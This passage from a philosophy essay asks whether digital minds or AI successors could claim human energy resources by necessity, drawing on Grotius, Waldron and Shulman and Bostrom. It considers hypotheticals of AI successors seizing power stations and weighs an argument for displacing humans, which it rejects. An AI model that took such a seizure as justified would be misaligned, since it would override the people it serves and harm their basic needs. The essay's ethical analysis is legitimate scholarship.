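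An owner who resists such a taking can be in the wrong. In a 1908 Vermont case, a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock, and the owner's employee cast it off. The boat was wrecked and the family was injured. The state's supreme court ruled that they could sue.

### From limits on copying to removal

Claimants must have no other way to meet the need, and they may take only what it requires. A harsher measure is therefore permissible only if the milder ones would fail.

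Limiting the creation of new minds is the mildest measure, since it takes nothing that anyone needs. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by imagining that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would soon restrict this, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to support each child or issuing a limited number of permits. If such rules would be fair to humans with that ability, they are fair to digital minds that have it, though they cannot help minds that already exist.

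Existing minds may need transfers from people with a surplus, and it matters how those transfers are divided. Suppose a government has 4.8 × 10¹² watts to distribute, enough for 8 billion humans at 600 watts each, and 792 billion digital minds also qualify. An equal share would be 6 watts, which is enough for minds that need a hundredth of what a human does but would leave the humans to die. Shulman and Bostrom point out that rationing by benefit would also favour digital minds, because the transfer that keeps a human alive for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year. Distributing power according to need would avoid both results, but it would take about 9.6 × 10¹² watts, which is twice the budget but only half of what the world now uses.

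If transfers were not enough, everyone might have to accept rationing. The world uses 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, and a decent life for every human takes about 5 × 10¹². Humans could give up 1.4 × 10¹³ watts before anyone had to live below that standard. If power stations turned 40% of this into electricity, it would run about 9 billion digital minds at 600 watts each. But those power stations would take years to build, so humans could hand over much less immediately.

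Shared use goes further than rationing, because the newcomers gain access to the source as well as a share of its output. Humans might have to let digital minds run in data centres on their land, connected to their grid. Sharing can also reduce the conflict, since a mind that does not object to interruptions could run at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and pause in the evening, when families are cooking.

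Relocation is harsher because people's homes are among their basic needs. A claimant could meet the equal-need condition only if the people who moved got homes as good as the ones they left. If a town stood on the only site for a power station that would keep a million minds alive, its residents might have to move on these terms. Such cases would be rare, since solar panels can go almost anywhere.

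The question of removing humans from Earth, or letting them die out, could arise only if there were too little to keep both humans and digital minds alive, even on minimal rations. Humans would then be owners in equal need, so under Grotius's rule they could keep what they live on. Someone who thinks this rule favours whoever got there first might propose a lottery instead, which would give each individual the same chance and would probably leave some humans and some digital minds alive.

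The best argument for removal is about numbers. If a human needs 600 watts and a digital mind needs 6, the power that saves one human could save a hundred digital minds. Many people think that a rescuer who cannot save everyone should save as many as possible. This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about super-beneficiaries, because it concerns lives rather than extra pleasure.

The principle of saving the greater number fits a rescuer with supplies to give out, such as a coastguard choosing between two sinking boats. Humans would be more like the people in one of the boats. Few people believe that a hundred strangers may take the last food from someone who will starve without it, even if giving it up would be admirable. Anyone who does believe this would have to explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five. If the hundred are digital minds, they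 may also be able to wait in storage, which the human cannot do.

### Which rights lapse, and for how long

Owning something involves several rights, and a shortage need not end them all. Writing about indigenous land claims, Reibold separates the rights to use land, access it, control what others do with it and benefit from it, for example by collecting rent. Reibold asks whether enforcing each right would leave anyone without basic necessities. The descendants of settlers need to keep living in their cities, so the original owners cannot simply take back the use of that land. But the original owners may still be entitled to rent from landlords who can afford to pay it.

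The same method limits what digital minds could claim. Suppose a town owns a power station, and a group of minds will die without half its output. The town loses the right to use that half, but the minds' need doesn't justify their owning the station, running it or selling its power to others. The town therefore keeps control and can charge for the electricity once the minds earn enough to pay.

In *The supersession thesis, climate change, and the rights of future people*, Truccone-Borgogno uses a distinction from the philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore. A right is fully superseded when the reasons for it no longer carry any weight, and partially superseded when they carry less. On the plain, partial supersession could entitle the Gs to more water than the Fs, provided the Fs had enough to live on.

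How much the humans keep can depend heavily on how far their right lapses. Suppose two humans hold the only 20 units of energy within reach, and they and eight digital minds need one unit each. If the humans' right lapsed entirely and everyone then shared equally, the humans would keep 4 units. If it lapsed only as far as the minds' needs required, the humans would keep 12.

Meyer and Waligore also distinguish final supersession, which ends a right permanently, from dormant supersession, which suspends it until circumstances change again. Dormant supersession fits Waldron's account of the stranded Fs, with whom the Gs must share at least until the Fs can practicably move. Digital minds reach that point when new power stations can power them or engineers can move them to computers in space. The expansion of industry would therefore end the duty to share that humans acquired in the early period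 and revive their right to exclude others.

A long stay can complicate this, because attachment may turn a temporary right into a permanent one. Calendar time might be a poor guide to how fast that happens. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 4,000 years during a four-year shortage, and might sincerely say that its people had always lived on Earth.

Even then, a love of the place would support a right to stay or visit, not a right to shut humans out. Humans could also reduce the problem by agreeing on an end date at the start. People who rent a house for a year may grow fond of it, but they cannot reasonably plan on keeping it. Digital minds might also spend most of their time in virtual places they could take with them.

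### What the successors would still owe

Suppose AI successors seized half the world's power stations while they had plenty of power, and two years later a disaster destroyed their own supply. They could then keep using what they needed, but on Harrison's view they would still owe reparation for the harm they did in those two years. Reparation has to come from the wrongdoer, so a payment from someone else would not count. It can come in stages, since Harrison thinks even a group with barely enough to live on can apologise sincerely, then make reforms and payments when circumstances allow. Waldron has since agreed that supersession does not cancel the compensation owed for the original wrong.

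It is less clear what successors would owe if they took power only when they would have died without it. Harrison holds that a justified taking creates no claim to reparation, even if it harms the owner, just as a careful driver owes nothing to a jaywalker who runs into the road. Grotius required restoration even when the taking was justified. In 1910, a Minnesota court similarly made a steamship's owner pay $500 for damage to a dock in Duluth, although it agreed that the crew had acted sensibly in keeping the ship tied there during a violent storm.

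The rule in the steamship case seems fairer for AI successors, because they would probably end up far richer than the humans who had helped them. If they took 5 × 10¹² watts from human supplies for four years, they would use about as much energy as the whole world now uses in one. The Sun gives off that much in less than two millionths of a second. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm could return the energy using a tiny share of its output, though no compensation could make up for the death of anyone who had needed it.

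Abundance creates a different problem for compensation. Harrison thinks reparation requires an injury. If the Bs took some of the As' resources without permission and both groups still flourished, the Bs might deserve punishment but would not have to compensate the As. By the same reasoning, successors in a very rich world could take most of what humans own and owe them no compensation, as long as the humans still lived well.

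Lambrecht argues that claims to redress should rest on the wrong itself rather than on injury. He cites an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man sneaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed without the owner ever finding out. The man has harmed nobody but has still wronged the owner. Basing claims on injury also makes it hard to justify redress for later generations. If successors moved all humans into space habitats, different couples would meet there and have different children. Those children could not claim that the move had left them worse off, because they would not have existed without it. Lambrecht argues that a theory based on wrongs avoids this problem. If he is right, successors would still owe redress after the people they had moved had died.

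### Whether the rule rewards those who cause shortages

If digital minds gain rights over human power stations by needing them, someone could create the need on purpose. A company might spend all its money on copies of digital minds and none on generators, expecting the public to supply the power. Truccone-Borgogno finds a similar perverse incentive in climate policy. By continuing to burn fossil fuels, people alive today can leave so little of the carbon budget that future people never acquire a right to their full share.

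Critics say that Waldron's thesis rewards injustice in this way. His main reply is that the prospect of supersession does not excuse an injustice now. This does not rule out a subtler proposal, to reject the thesis in public even if it is true, so that it tempts nobody to commit injustice. Waldron answers that this would be like hanging an innocent man to deter criminals. In the example of the plain, it would mean letting the Fs' children die of thirst to discourage future raiders.

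This answer depends on a view of what justice is. In a footnote, Waldron says he treats the demands of justice as uncompromising, not as rules that people may adjust to improve the system as a whole. Someone who thinks of justice as a set of public rules would ask how people will behave under each rule, and would count it against a rule that it let anyone gain by deliberately creating need.

The disagreement matters less for digital minds, because governments can deter the makers without harming the minds. They could require a bond, seize the assets of a company that breaks the rule, and prosecute its directors. Waldron likewise thinks that people who carry out ethnic cleansing should face trial, even if their descendants later gain a right to stay. Seizure and prosecution fail if the makers are bankrupt or too powerful for any court, which is a reason to collect the bond before they can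 create anyone.

Digital minds could copy themselves, so some of those who caused a shortage would also have claims on what was left. Truccone-Borgogno accepts that a group's responsibility for a shortage might affect the terms on which others must share with it. A mind that knowingly copied itself until the power ran out might be entitled only to the minimum it needed to survive. Its copies would have had no say in being made, so they would have the same claim as any other blameless mind.

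### Shares agreed in advance

Humans and digital minds might do better to agree on how to divide resources before any shortage arrives. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. One gives everything to humans, another gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

They estimate that a total utilitarian would consider the compromise about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Each side would therefore give up little to avoid the risk of getting nothing. The compromise also makes sense for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct.

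If the resources include the Sun's whole output, a 0.01% share for humans is 3.8 × 10²² watts, or 2 billion times present world energy use. Each person alive today would have about 4.6 × 10¹² watts, nearly enough to give everyone on Earth a decent life. Leaving Earth its sunlight would take only a tiny part of the human share.

But the percentage is dangerous while the total energy supply is small. If humans received 0.01% of the energy the world uses now, each person would have about a quarter of a watt, and a human body needs about 100 watts. The share would give everyone enough energy for a decent life only once total supply passed 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 2,600 times present use. That is nearly a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so industry would already have to be largely in space. An agreement for the early period would therefore need a floor. It could promise humans 0.01% or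 5 × 10¹² watts, whichever was greater, and raise the floor if the human population grew.

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easy to describe a future in which both humans and digital minds do very well, but harder to stop one group from trampling the other later. If every digital mind had a vote, humans would soon be a tiny minority, and the majority would control taxes and property law. One proposal is to create a large majority of digital minds that live well, want to preserve the arrangement, and design later minds to want the same.

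Building loyalty into digital minds also raises an ethical problem, much as many people would object to parents genetically engineering their children to obey. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. A mild preference for respecting human rights might cause it no inner conflict and leave it free to pursue its own life.

They also ask whether the guarantee would be fair. They suggest that a being's moral status should not depend on what it is made of or how it came to exist, provided its abilities and experiences are the same. A privilege reserved for biological beings would violate this principle, but a rule protecting existing individuals from newcomers who could outcompete them would not, if it also covered older digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to push wages so low that obsolete digital minds could not survive on them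 either, so those minds would have their own reason to support such a rule.

### Four cases

The table applies the conditions of necessity to the four situations in which someone might claim that AI successors need what humans hold.

| Situation | Is there need scarcity? | What need permits | When the permission ends | Does need justify displacing humans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant industry in space | No | No claim on what humans live on; minds without power can claim it from whoever is hoarding it | Any earlier duty of humans to share ends here | No |
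| Short power shortage on Earth | Possibly, if someone creates billions of minds before the means to run them | Limits on new minds, transfers, rationing and shared use; relocation within Earth only in rare cases | When new supply can run the minds | No |
| Race between rivals | Rarely; the usual shortage is of first place | At most, paid and temporary use of what defence requires | When the danger passes | No |
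| Unchecked copying | Yes, eventually | Limits on copying, then support from the makers, then a share of what humans can spare | When copying stops and supply catches up | No |

The power shortage gives digital minds their strongest claim. If 2 billion of them needed 600 watts each, they would use 1.2 × 10¹² watts in total, more than a third of the world's electricity use in 2025. If they took turns, with half of them in storage at any time, they would need less than a fifth. Humans would feel a cut of that size, but governments could protect the poorest by making the heaviest users bear most of it.

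Grotius's rule that people must first try every other way out would require a racer to offer its rival a treaty before taking anything from humans. Even if the racer didn't trust its rival to keep a treaty, it would have to show that it had tried to make one.

Copying could produce the most severe shortage, but displacing humans would do almost nothing to relieve it. Suppose digital minds filled the Solar System under the 0.01% agreement, used all of their 99.99%, and still doubled in number every year. Seizing the human share would let them support about 0.01% more minds. They would add that many in 76 minutes and be short of power again. At 1% annual growth, the human share would last them less than four days.
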